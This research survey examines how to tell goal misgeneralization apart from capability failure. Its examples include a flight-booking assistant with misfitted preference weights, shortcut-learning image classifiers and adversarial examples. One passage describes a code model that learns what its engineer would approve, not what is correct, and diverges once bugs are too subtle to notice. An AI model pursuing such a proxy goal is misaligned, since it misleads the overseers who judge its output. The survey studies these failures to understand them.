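Shah and colleagues give an example with no neural network or reinforcement learning. An assistant books flights for Alice. It scores each flight using a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops and whether any part is at night, then books the flight with the highest score. It learns her preferences by searching for weights that reproduce her past bookings.

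Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], meaning that she dislikes high prices and night flights, and strongly dislikes stops. The assistant happens to find [1, −5, 2], so it acts as though she likes high prices and night flights. The table shows why these weights also fit her bookings. The first six flights come from the paper's two training choices. The last three are a hypothetical later choice in which every flight is non-stop.

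| Occasion | Price | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First booking (chosen) | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First booking | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First booking | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking (chosen) | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second booking | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second booking | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| Later booking | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
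| Later booking | 6 | 0 | No | −6 | 6 |
| Later booking | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights lead to the same choice of flight on the first two occasions. On the third, Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight, the worst of the three flights for her. In the paper's own test case, the assistant also picks the worst flight available.

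We can infer little about the weight on price from the two bookings because the chosen flight was the only nonstop option both times. The bookings require that 3θ<sub>cost</sub> ≥ θ<sub>stops</sub>, that θ<sub>night</sub> ≥ θ<sub>cost</sub> + θ<sub>stops</sub> and that θ<sub>cost</sub> + θ<sub>night</sub> ≥ θ<sub>stops</sub>. With the weight on stops fixed at −5, the weight on price can be anything from about −1.67 upwards, including every positive number, provided the weight on night flights is high enough.

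Shah and colleagues call the meaning of "quick tuning" here a thorny question. For the sake of the example, they assume a developer can change the three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, with weights [1, 0, 0], and of choosing as Alice would. It can't choose the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because it lacks the necessary feature. Since the assistant could act on Alice's real preferences but acts on different ones, the case counts as goal misgeneralization.

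The example shows that reward training is not essential. But it is an easy case, because the assistant picks whatever maximises a stored score, much like the robots that plan by search. The assistant could also be described as having the right goal, booking what Alice would like, but a false belief about what she likes. The weight of 1 on price could represent either a wrong goal or a false belief. We don't need to decide which it is to apply the definition, because the definition depends only on what the assistant does and what a developer could quickly make it do.

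### Optimal under every shift

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) approach the subject through another problem, which is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly even where its developers can't check the answers. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and a diamond for the utility, the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow into a decision means the system has that information when it decides.

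The snow classifier fits into such a diagram. The photograph depends on the animal and the background, the classifier chooses a label based on the photograph, and the utility depends on the label and the animal. A distribution shift is an intervention, written σ, that changes how some of the variables are generated. For example, swapping the backgrounds is an intervention on the background variable.

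Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from each intervention, or shift, to the policy the system would follow under it. An agent is robustly capable if its policy for each shift is optimal under that shift. In their main example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. It learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A robustly capable system stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is.

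Goal misgeneralization then occurs when a system is robustly capable on the training distributions, as measured by the training utility U, but does very badly by U on the new distributions, where it is robustly capable by some other utility Ũ.

The impossibility lemma needs two more definitions. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if they have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some shift, every optimal policy for Ũ is very bad for U. If training is ambiguous between two such utilities, and the training method may return any system that is robustly capable on the training distributions, then it may return one that goal misgeneralises. This is because a system that maximises Ũ everywhere also does as well as possible by U in training, so nothing in training rules it out.

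The snow classifier is an exact example of this, with U rewarding the right animal and Ũ rewarding the right background. Friedl and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every training label right. One model learns to predict whether code is correct, and another learns to predict what the engineer would say. The two models behave identically until they meet a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

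The lemma proves that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some systems than others that do equally well in training, because some rules are easier to learn. The choice of what to optimise can matter too. For reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that approximately maximising average reward can produce goal misgeneralization, while approximately minimising the worst expected regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) cannot.

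Friedl and colleagues state that their descriptions and results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, a design that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025. This is mathematically correct, because a system that answers one question makes a decision in the diagram's sense, just as a robot does. However, the definition puts no limit on Ũ, so it does not settle whether such a system has a goal. If a network was perfect in training and gives nonsense labels afterwards, some utility rewards exactly those labels. The network is optimal under that utility, so the collapse argument applies again.

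Friedl and colleagues' requirement that policies be optimal has the opposite problem, because it excludes nearly every real system. If a classifier labelled 99% of its training photographs correctly but could have labelled them all correctly, it was not robustly capable in training, so nothing it does later can count as goal misgeneralization. A CoinRun agent that sometimes died on its training levels would also be excluded. Shah and colleagues require only good performance, and Langosco and colleagues allow for random mistakes, so their definitions can apply to real systems. Friedl and colleagues' definition would be more useful if it required only nearly optimal policies, but it would then have to specify how close to optimal a policy must be.

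Suppose, generously, that the snow classifier is exactly as perfect as the toy example makes it. The definitions then give these verdicts on its errors:

| Definition | If brief tuning gets it to name the animals | If brief tuning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Depends on the list of candidate goals | Depends on the list of candidate goals |
| Chen and colleagues | Misaligned | No verdict |
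| Shah and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization | Failure of capability |
| Friedl and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |

The same term means different things in the last two rows. Friedl and colleagues apply it when a system is competent at the wrong task. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could be tuned to do the right task. Their usage seems better, since a network that can't recognise a husky at all has failed to acquire an ability, however well it detects snow. But whether a system meets their definition depends heavily on the tuning.

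### How quick is quick?

Ribeiro and colleagues trained their wolf and husky classifier on only 20 photographs. Suppose that training it on another 20, with the backgrounds swapped, made it good at telling the animals apart. This would not be quick compared with the classifier's own training, because it would double the data. But Ribeiro and colleagues took the early layers from an existing image-recognition network, and 20 photographs are very few compared with the data used to train that network. Whether the extra training counts as quick therefore depends on where "from scratch" begins, which Shah and colleagues, who call their definition of capability provisional, don't specify.

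Two models can also fail a test identically before tuning even though only one has the latent ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes to tell them apart by how much information each model absorbs during tuning. The measure is the number of bits needed to encode the training labels one after another while the model learns from them, minus the number needed to encode the same labels with the tuned model.

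A network that starts by guessing between two equally likely labels has a loss of one bit per photograph. If it becomes certain and correct after five photographs, it has absorbed about five bits. If it keeps guessing for 5,000 photographs first, it has absorbed about 5,000. The lower the figure, the more it suggests that tuning brought out an existing ability rather than teaching a new one. But the measure depends explicitly on the training algorithm, so a better way of tuning could make the same ability look more latent.

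A number of bits also has no natural cut-off. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on pairs of medical terms and their catalogue identifiers, and measured how quickly it learned them instead of whether it did. The strongest predictor of fast learning was latent knowledge, meaning information already in the pretrained model that did not reliably appear in its most probable answer. More speculatively, they suggest that fine-tuning mostly shifts probability towards an identifier that the model already weakly associated with the term. If so, many abilities are partly present, and "capable" is a matter of degree.

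*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and reward training do not divide into one method that only brings out existing abilities and another that creates new ones. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, and reward training that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do. A developer therefore can't tell from the type of training whether a round of tuning revealed an ability or added one.

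### Goals too trivial to count

Shah and colleagues require a "non-trivial" task before they attribute a goal, but they do not define the term. This matters for their upside-down agent, which got stuck near the top of the map. They classify this as a capability failure because the agent did nothing coherent. However, the same behavior would be highly competent if the agent's goal were to go to that spot and stay there. Most people would not take that goal seriously, but it would be useful to have a stated reason for excluding it.

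Intermediate behaviour raises the same difficulty. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, though it did not ignore the apples. They place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. This describes the behaviour fairly, but if any point on a spectrum can count as a goal, an observer will usually find one that fits.

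*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) suggests a way to exclude trivial goals. It compares how often a policy results from optimising randomly chosen reward functions with how often it appears when policies are chosen at random. A policy that appears more often in the first case is more likely to be aiming at something. This makes sense for an agent that moves around, because wandering in circles is seldom the best way to get a high reward. It fails for a classifier. If each label for each photograph gets an independent random score, every labelling rule is equally likely to be the best, so the snow rule, the animal rule and an arbitrary rule all count as equally goal-directed.

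*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes the predictive approach that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, and allows a system to have a goal at any level of competence. The paper points out that a policy that does as badly as possible at a goal can score as high as one that does as well as possible, since neither result is likely to be an accident. On the swapped photographs, the snow classifier would therefore be just as directed towards naming animals as a flawless classifier. On an equal mixture of ordinary and swapped photographs, it would be right half the time and score zero. The paper allows that one might prefer to give a negative score to a system that does as badly as possible, but a negative score for naming animals would still not show that the classifier responds to snow.

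### Ability in a system that never tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By trying they mean only that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output. They propose testing this by checking that the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same under other changes.

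Their account has to explain why some successes are not evidence of ability. They imagine a man called Kevin who tries to separate Ming vases from forgeries by sorting them into good and bad condition. If only the forgeries happen to be battered, Kevin sorts every vase correctly but still can't detect a forgery. Like the snow rule, his method relies on a feature that happens to match the right answer.

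On the swapped photographs, the snow classifier fails the test for trying to name the animal, because its label stays the same when a wolf replaces the husky in the snow but changes when the snow is removed. Harding and Sharadin discard outputs that were not attempts before they measure success. This excludes all of the classifier's answers on these photographs, so its mistakes there don't show whether it is able to recognise a husky.

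Harding and Sharadin face the same problem with an imagined language model, trained against hate speech so successfully that no prompt can get it to try to produce any. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, though they are not sure that this claim has a definite truth value, and they would want to say that the model had lost the ability. One repair they consider is to look for another action that the model is reasonably likely to perform and that would produce the result if attempted. The only other action the snow classifier is reasonably likely to perform is detecting snow, which gives the wrong animal on every swapped photograph, so on the repaired account it is unable to tell a wolf from a husky.

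Fine-tuning does not change that conclusion, because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so a tuned network is a new model. On their view, if tuning took very little computing power, its success is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. Shah and colleagues instead define having the ability in terms of that success.

The test for trying also depends on where developers will use the model, since Harding and Sharadin consider only changes to the input that could occur there. In a place where wolves always stand in snow and huskies never do, the animal can't change without the background changing too, so the snow classifier counts as trying to name the animal, and it always succeeds. If developers use the same network where backgrounds vary, it no longer counts as trying to name the animal.

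These definitions are much easier to apply to language models, because a user can change the prompt without changing the network. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to a pretrained model that can't answer a test in the required format but may still show the competence in the probabilities it gives to different continuations. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a single failure rarely rules out an ability that there is otherwise good reason to attribute, since extra demands in the task or interference inside the model can hide it.

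A classifier with two labels cannot fail by misunderstanding instructions or getting a format wrong. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports an argument by José Hernández-Orallo that researchers should evaluate specialised systems by their tasks and more general ones by their abilities. A network that can only answer "wolf" or "husky" is about as specialised as a system can be, so its record on each kind of photograph may be all there is to evaluate.

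## Is a classifier that relies on the wrong cue incompetent or competent at the wrong task?

Shah and colleagues say that shortcuts in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization, and they list four cases from other researchers' work. A skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. A network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays was more likely to find it in images from hospitals with sicker patients. A network trained to identify criminals from their faces may have learned to tell frowns from smiles. The wolf and husky classifier detected snow.

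For each case, the paper lists the intended goal, the goal the network seems to have pursued instead, and the capability that carried over, which is always "image feature detection". For agents, it lists skills that an agent could turn out to lack, such as dodging monsters and traversing an environment. Image feature detection is so general that a network could hardly lack it, so naming it only adds a description afterwards. Any network whose output depends on the picture detects some feature of it, even if its labels are nonsense.

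Researchers can test a narrower claim, such as that the network detects rulers reliably on every kind of lesion, including combinations absent from its training data. Of the four cases, only the snow classifier comes with evidence like this, and Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it to rely on snow. Being more likely to call a lesion malignant when a ruler is present is much weaker evidence than the near-optimal score on some other task that Shah and colleagues require before they attribute a goal. A network that used the ruler as one clue among many would show the same tendency. A doctor who knows that a hospital's patients are unusually sick might also expect more pneumonia there, but that wouldn't mean the doctor's goal was to identify the hospital.

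Their definition also requires that brief tuning could get the network to do the intended task in the new conditions. The network for detecting criminals almost certainly fails this test. There is no good reason to think that a face shows whether someone is a criminal (Shah and colleagues say they don't endorse such research), and tuning can't teach a network to find information that a picture doesn't contain. For lesions and X-rays, the answer depends on whether a network that relies on rulers has also learned what a tumour looks like.

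### Cats with elephant skin

Making two cues disagree can show which one a network follows. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard design for image recognition. All four were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

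The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 photographs of textures. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so each network could recognise both cues when they appeared separately. A program then combined the shapes and textures into 1,280 images. The networks and ten people sorted these into the 16 categories, and the researchers told the people there was no right or wrong answer.

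A network shown a picture of a cat with elephant skin can answer "cat", "elephant" or something else, such as "truck". "Cat" or "elephant" suggests that the network still detects something real in the picture, while "truck" suggests that it has stopped working on such pictures. In principle, the test therefore measures both kinds of robustness. The share of answers that match either cue is evidence about capability, and how those answers split between the cues is evidence about the objective, if the developers intended the network to classify by shape.

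The published percentages cover only the division between the cues:

| Who classified the images | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These figures leave out every answer that matched neither cue. A program that guessed at random among the 16 categories would match the shape as often as the texture, so it would score 50% for shape, closer to the human score than any of the four networks' scores. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

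Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the missing part in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They averaged results over many CNNs trained on ImageNet, first letting the networks give any label they had learned and then limiting them to a preselected set. The last two columns are derived from their figures.

| Labels allowed | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape as a share of matching answers |
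|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 21% | 75% | 16% |
| Preselected | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

When the networks could give any label, about three answers in four matched neither cue. Limiting the labels also made the networks seem to favour shape much more. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose first choice is "rabbit" and whose second is "cat". If "rabbit" is not on the list, the network gets credit for recognising a cat. They also note that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy has the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. A rise in the ratio may only mean that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

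Flaws in these images may explain the usual failure, which looks like a lack of capability. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. In one image, a keyboard had so much elephant texture on it that its shape was unrecognisable. When they built a new set from classes that people recognise easily by shape or by texture, agreement rose to 0.98 and 0.80. CNNs also did much better on the new images, naming the shape correctly 46% of the time and the texture 63%, so much of their apparent incompetence came from the original test.

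Other researchers doubt that texture is the right name for the rival cue. The main objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) is that the texture in the original images included colour and small pieces of shape. The texture also covered both the object and the background, which gave the texture class more of the picture. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

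Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of the 16 categories, and tested 20 people on the same images. A filter smoothed away texture. Cutting the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, and a six-by-six grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the shape of the object's parts. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without overall shape, but only 28% without local shape. Without local shape, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

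The comparison is slightly biased against texture. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied heavily on texture might still classify images well with half of it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that local shape matters a lot than that texture matters little.

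An observer can easily name the wrong task. Someone who decided from the cue-conflict images that ResNet-50's goal was to recognise textures would expect it to do badly on smoothed photographs, but it did fairly well. Burgert and colleagues point out that a network may follow a cue in conflict images because the cue is more prominent there, even if the network depends on other cues in ordinary pictures. They also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture, so the rival cue probably has to be identified separately for each kind of system.

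Geirhos and colleagues also showed that training data largely determined the preference for texture. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape share on the conflict images was 81%, compared with 22% for the original network. This shows that the architecture can learn shape, but it is little evidence of whether the original network had already learned it, because the 81% came from training on a new dataset.

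### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for abilities that a trained network already has. The early layers of a classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer scores each label by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The method keeps the early layers unchanged and replaces the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of pictures in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. If the network never learned to recognise the animal, new weights on the old features should not help much.

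Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the network must tell land birds from water birds. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures (95%), the background matches the bird, with water birds over water and land birds over land. The researchers report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Before retraining any layers, they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. They also made versions of the training set in which the background matched the bird in half the pictures or in all of them.

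| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any birds on the wrong background. On its worst group it did worse than chance, much like the snow classifier. With the background removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds against grey, which scored 95.5%, so it could evidently recognise them all along.

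In a separate set of runs on the version with 95% matching backgrounds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The gain was larger, from 46.9% to 88.3%, in judging hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 1% of that training set, and the network had learned to use sex as a clue to hair colour. The gains on two language tasks were smaller, from 65.9% to 74.7% in judging whether one sentence contradicts another and from 55.6% to 70.1% in spotting toxic comments.

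By Shah and colleagues' definition, the bird classifier therefore looks like a case of goal misgeneralization. But Kirichenko and colleagues also found that its score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. So the network seems to add up two pieces of evidence and give the background too much weight, rather than ignore the bird. That weight was reasonable in training, where the background matched the bird in 95% of pictures. Retraining even lowered average accuracy slightly, from 98.1% to 94.2%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. As with the flight-booking assistant, one could say that the network had the right task and a false belief, here about how much backgrounds reveal. The experiment is compatible with that description, but it shows that the network can recognise birds.

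The bird classifier had a head start because its early layers came from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains many animals. To remove this help, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to learn. The bottom half was harder and came from one of three pairs: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. In the strictest version, each top digit always appeared with the same bottom class in training, and the developers wanted the network to classify by the bottom half.

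On test pictures with mismatched halves, all three networks scored 0% on their worst group. They had learned to read the digit at the top. But a simple classifier trained on the frozen features could recover the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, though not for the cars and trucks. When the halves agreed in only 99% of the training pictures, the classifier succeeded with all three pairs.

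The clothes and vehicle networks failed in the same way for different reasons. The clothes network had learned to tell coats from dresses but did not use this ability in its answers, so it was competent at the wrong task. The vehicle network was just as good at the wrong task but seems never to have properly learned the right one, so Shah and colleagues would have to call its failure one of capability. No test on ordinary pictures could have distinguished the two networks, because both based their answers entirely on the top half of the picture.

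The evidence from last-layer retraining is less clear for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet pictures, which raised the shape share from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such pictures. It also cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%. The features seem to contain some usable information about shape, but much less than full training can provide. The retraining took minutes on a single graphics processor, but it used 1.2 million pictures.

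Kirichenko and colleagues also examined a network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on ordinary and repainted pictures together and then on ordinary pictures again. It was more accurate than the standard network on every collection they tried, and it was better at locating objects. Yet its shape share was 20.5%, almost the same as the standard network's. They suggest that it had learned good shape features but that its last layer gave them little weight. If so, we can't tell from a low score on cue-conflict images whether a network fails to detect shape or detects it but gives texture more weight.

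*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data, the setting most relevant to the ruler and hospital examples. Retraining can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the retrained classifier remains susceptible to misleading cues. A higher score after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the network now relies on the lesion.

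The method is also limited as evidence about a network's goals. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the bird experiment, training networks to name the background with the bird as the misleading cue, and got similar results. Networks apparently learn both features whichever one the developer wants, so looking at the early layers would not reveal which task a network was pursuing. The difference lies mostly in the last layer's weights, which could equally well represent a goal or a belief about the evidence.

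### Learning from wrong labels

All these shortcuts are cues that people can see. The panda that commenters on *2-D Robustness* argued about, by contrast, is an adversarial example, a picture that a classifier mislabels after a change too small for people to notice. If the change is meaningless to people, the network may seem to have simply broken.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the right label, and that networks learn to use them. They put this in terms of a feature f, any function that turns a picture x into a number, and a label y that is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive (or at least doesn't fall below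 zero) after an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

E[ min<sub>δ</sub> y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ ≥ 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but an opponent can reverse it. Training on the usual loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because both reduce that loss.

To illustrate the test of this idea with wolves and huskies, suppose a developer labels the swapped photographs with the snow classifier's answers and trains a new network only on them. Every label is wrong, since the huskies in snow are marked "wolf" and the wolves on grass are marked "husky". The new network could learn that snow means "wolf", and would then get all of the original photographs right, because the wolves in them stood in snow. Or it could learn that an animal that looks like a husky is a "wolf", and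 get them all wrong. A high score on the original photographs would show that the wrong labels followed a cue that predicts the correct answer there.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on cues that people can't see. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and assigned each class a fixed wrong class as its target. They changed each training picture very slightly until an ordinary network gave the target label, then replaced the true label with the target. To a person, every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled. A network that learned from what people see would get almost every clean test picture wrong, and guessing would get 10% right. A new network trained on the altered pictures got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. When the wrong class was picked at random for each picture, the network got 63.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet,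 accuracy was 64.4% with fixed targets and 87.9% with random ones.

The tiny changes must therefore have carried information about what real members of the target class look like. However, some visible information about the target class evidently leaked in with them, which explains part of the higher figure. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier, restricted to robust features, on the randomly relabelled set, and it reached 23.5% on clean pictures. When trained on the set with fixed targets, the same classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, so the 43.7% is much more reliable evidence.

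*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) objects that the changes to the pictures aren't needed. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it was right on 63.1% of test pictures, and had it label the 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong, with its wrong labels, and didn't alter the pictures. A new network trained on these mistakes was right on 49.7% of the test pictures. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, so the second network partly recovers the first.

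Ilyas's team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this is close to their own view. A half-trained network might call a horse on a green background a frog, because frogs in the training set often have green behind them. A second network that learns "green means frog" from this mistake will do fairly well on real frogs. If the first network's mistakes had followed useless cues, a network trained on them would have done poorly on real images.

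Another of Wallace's experiments makes it harder to treat this as proof of competence. He trained a network to read handwritten digits, used it to label pictures of clothing as digits, and trained a new network on the labeled pictures, in which a dress might be an "8". The new network then read real digits with 91% accuracy. The first network was clearly still applying its digit-reading procedure to the clothing, but it is hard to say what task it was doing competently, since the pictures contained no digits. Mistakes regular enough to train another network on aren't random, but they don't show that the first network was doing some other task well.

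### Changes that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples of a different kind. The standard method changes a picture step by step in whatever direction makes the attacked network f more confident in the target label. Nakkiran added ten more networks f<sub>i</sub> of the same design, trained from different random starting points, and looked for changes that would fool f but leave the others giving the true label. Where L is the loss, the method minimises

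L(f, x, target label) + average over i of L(f<sub>i</sub>, x, true label)

These changes fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the target label only 0.8% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the network trained on the altered pictures got just 2.5% of clean pictures right. It had learned what a person would learn from the mislabelled pictures, and gave the label one place after the true one 75.9% of the time.

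Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile cues. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and tolerates a change of 0.9 to the picture. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 on the same scale. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, and it became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

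Engstrom and colleagues replied that removing the bugs would not be enough, because some adversarial examples exploit cues that are useful on ordinary pictures. They said they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can also be bugs. This is fair, since they acknowledged in a footnote to the original paper that there may be other causes, although the title invites the stronger reading.

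More recent work suggests ways to tell the two apart. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call an example an "adversarial bug" if it fools a network by some means other than adding or removing predictive features. They train four more copies of the attacked network and compare the copies' average output on the original and altered pictures. They then divide the difference by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the copies also respond as if the class had changed, while a result near 0 means that the alteration exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

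Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered pictures, as they had done with the training pictures. If the alteration added a real cue, the classifier should still give the wrong label after these edits. The table shows their results beside Nakkiran's, which come from a separate experiment with a smaller limit on the size of the alteration.

| Test | Standard changes | Changes designed not to fool other networks |
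|---|---|---|
| A newly trained network also gives the target label (Nakkiran) | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled pictures (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Target label survives flips, crops and so on (Crawford and colleagues) | 95.1% | 3.9% |
| True label returns after flips, crops and so on (Crawford and colleagues) | 4.5% | 85.7% |

Bugs also occur when no one sets out to build them. Crawford and colleagues found that when standard attacks made very small changes, a sizable share of the successful examples were bugs. With larger changes, most of the successful examples used predictive features. They expect the two kinds to lie on a spectrum. Their method assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn much the same features, which they acknowledge won't hold for every design and dataset.

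### What this settles about the panda

In the forum dispute over whether the panda misclassification was a failure of capability or of objective, the commenter who had brought up the planning robots blamed the training objective. In this commenter's view, to the extent that the failure isn't one of capability, it happens because training rewards the network for using fragile cues and doesn't reward it for withstanding attacks.

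Not every such error is a failure of capability, even when the network has no optimiser. The network can still respond reliably to a cue that carries over to new pictures, and it usually does after standard changes that are fairly large. The altered panda may contain faint patterns that distinguish the other animal in ordinary photographs. People may be able to detect some of these patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images, and did well above chance for most of them.

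The objective reading is only partly supported. The same faint patterns help the network label ordinary pandas correctly, so it is odd to say that a network using them is pursuing something other than accurate classification. Blaming the training objective fits Ilyas and colleagues' evidence best, and they similarly attribute the problem to a mismatch between the loss and a standard of similarity that people impose from outside. But this explanation doesn't cover adversarial examples that are bugs, which exploit no useful cue.

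A rival explanation makes even the feature cases look more like a defect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. As a result, activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is normally too weak to matter, but an attacker can activate many features a little, so that their interference adds up to a strong false signal. On this account, a fresh network can learn from the relabelled pictures because the changes contain combinations of useful features. Interference among its own features, rather than a faint pattern that belongs to the target class, would mislead the attacked network, and that sounds like a flaw in its abilities.

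Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which features share units, makes networks easier to attack. In small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, more sharing made attacks easier, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced the sharing. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. Superposition is therefore a plausible contributing cause of vulnerability to attacks, but they haven't established it as the main one.

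Experiments can partly settle which description fits a particular altered panda. A researcher could flip or crop the picture, and show it to several independently trained networks. If the wrong label disappears, the change exploited a quirk of one network. If it persists, the network is responding to something that other networks have also learned. The change is also too small for people to notice, so we shouldn't assume that the altered panda belongs with the feature cases.

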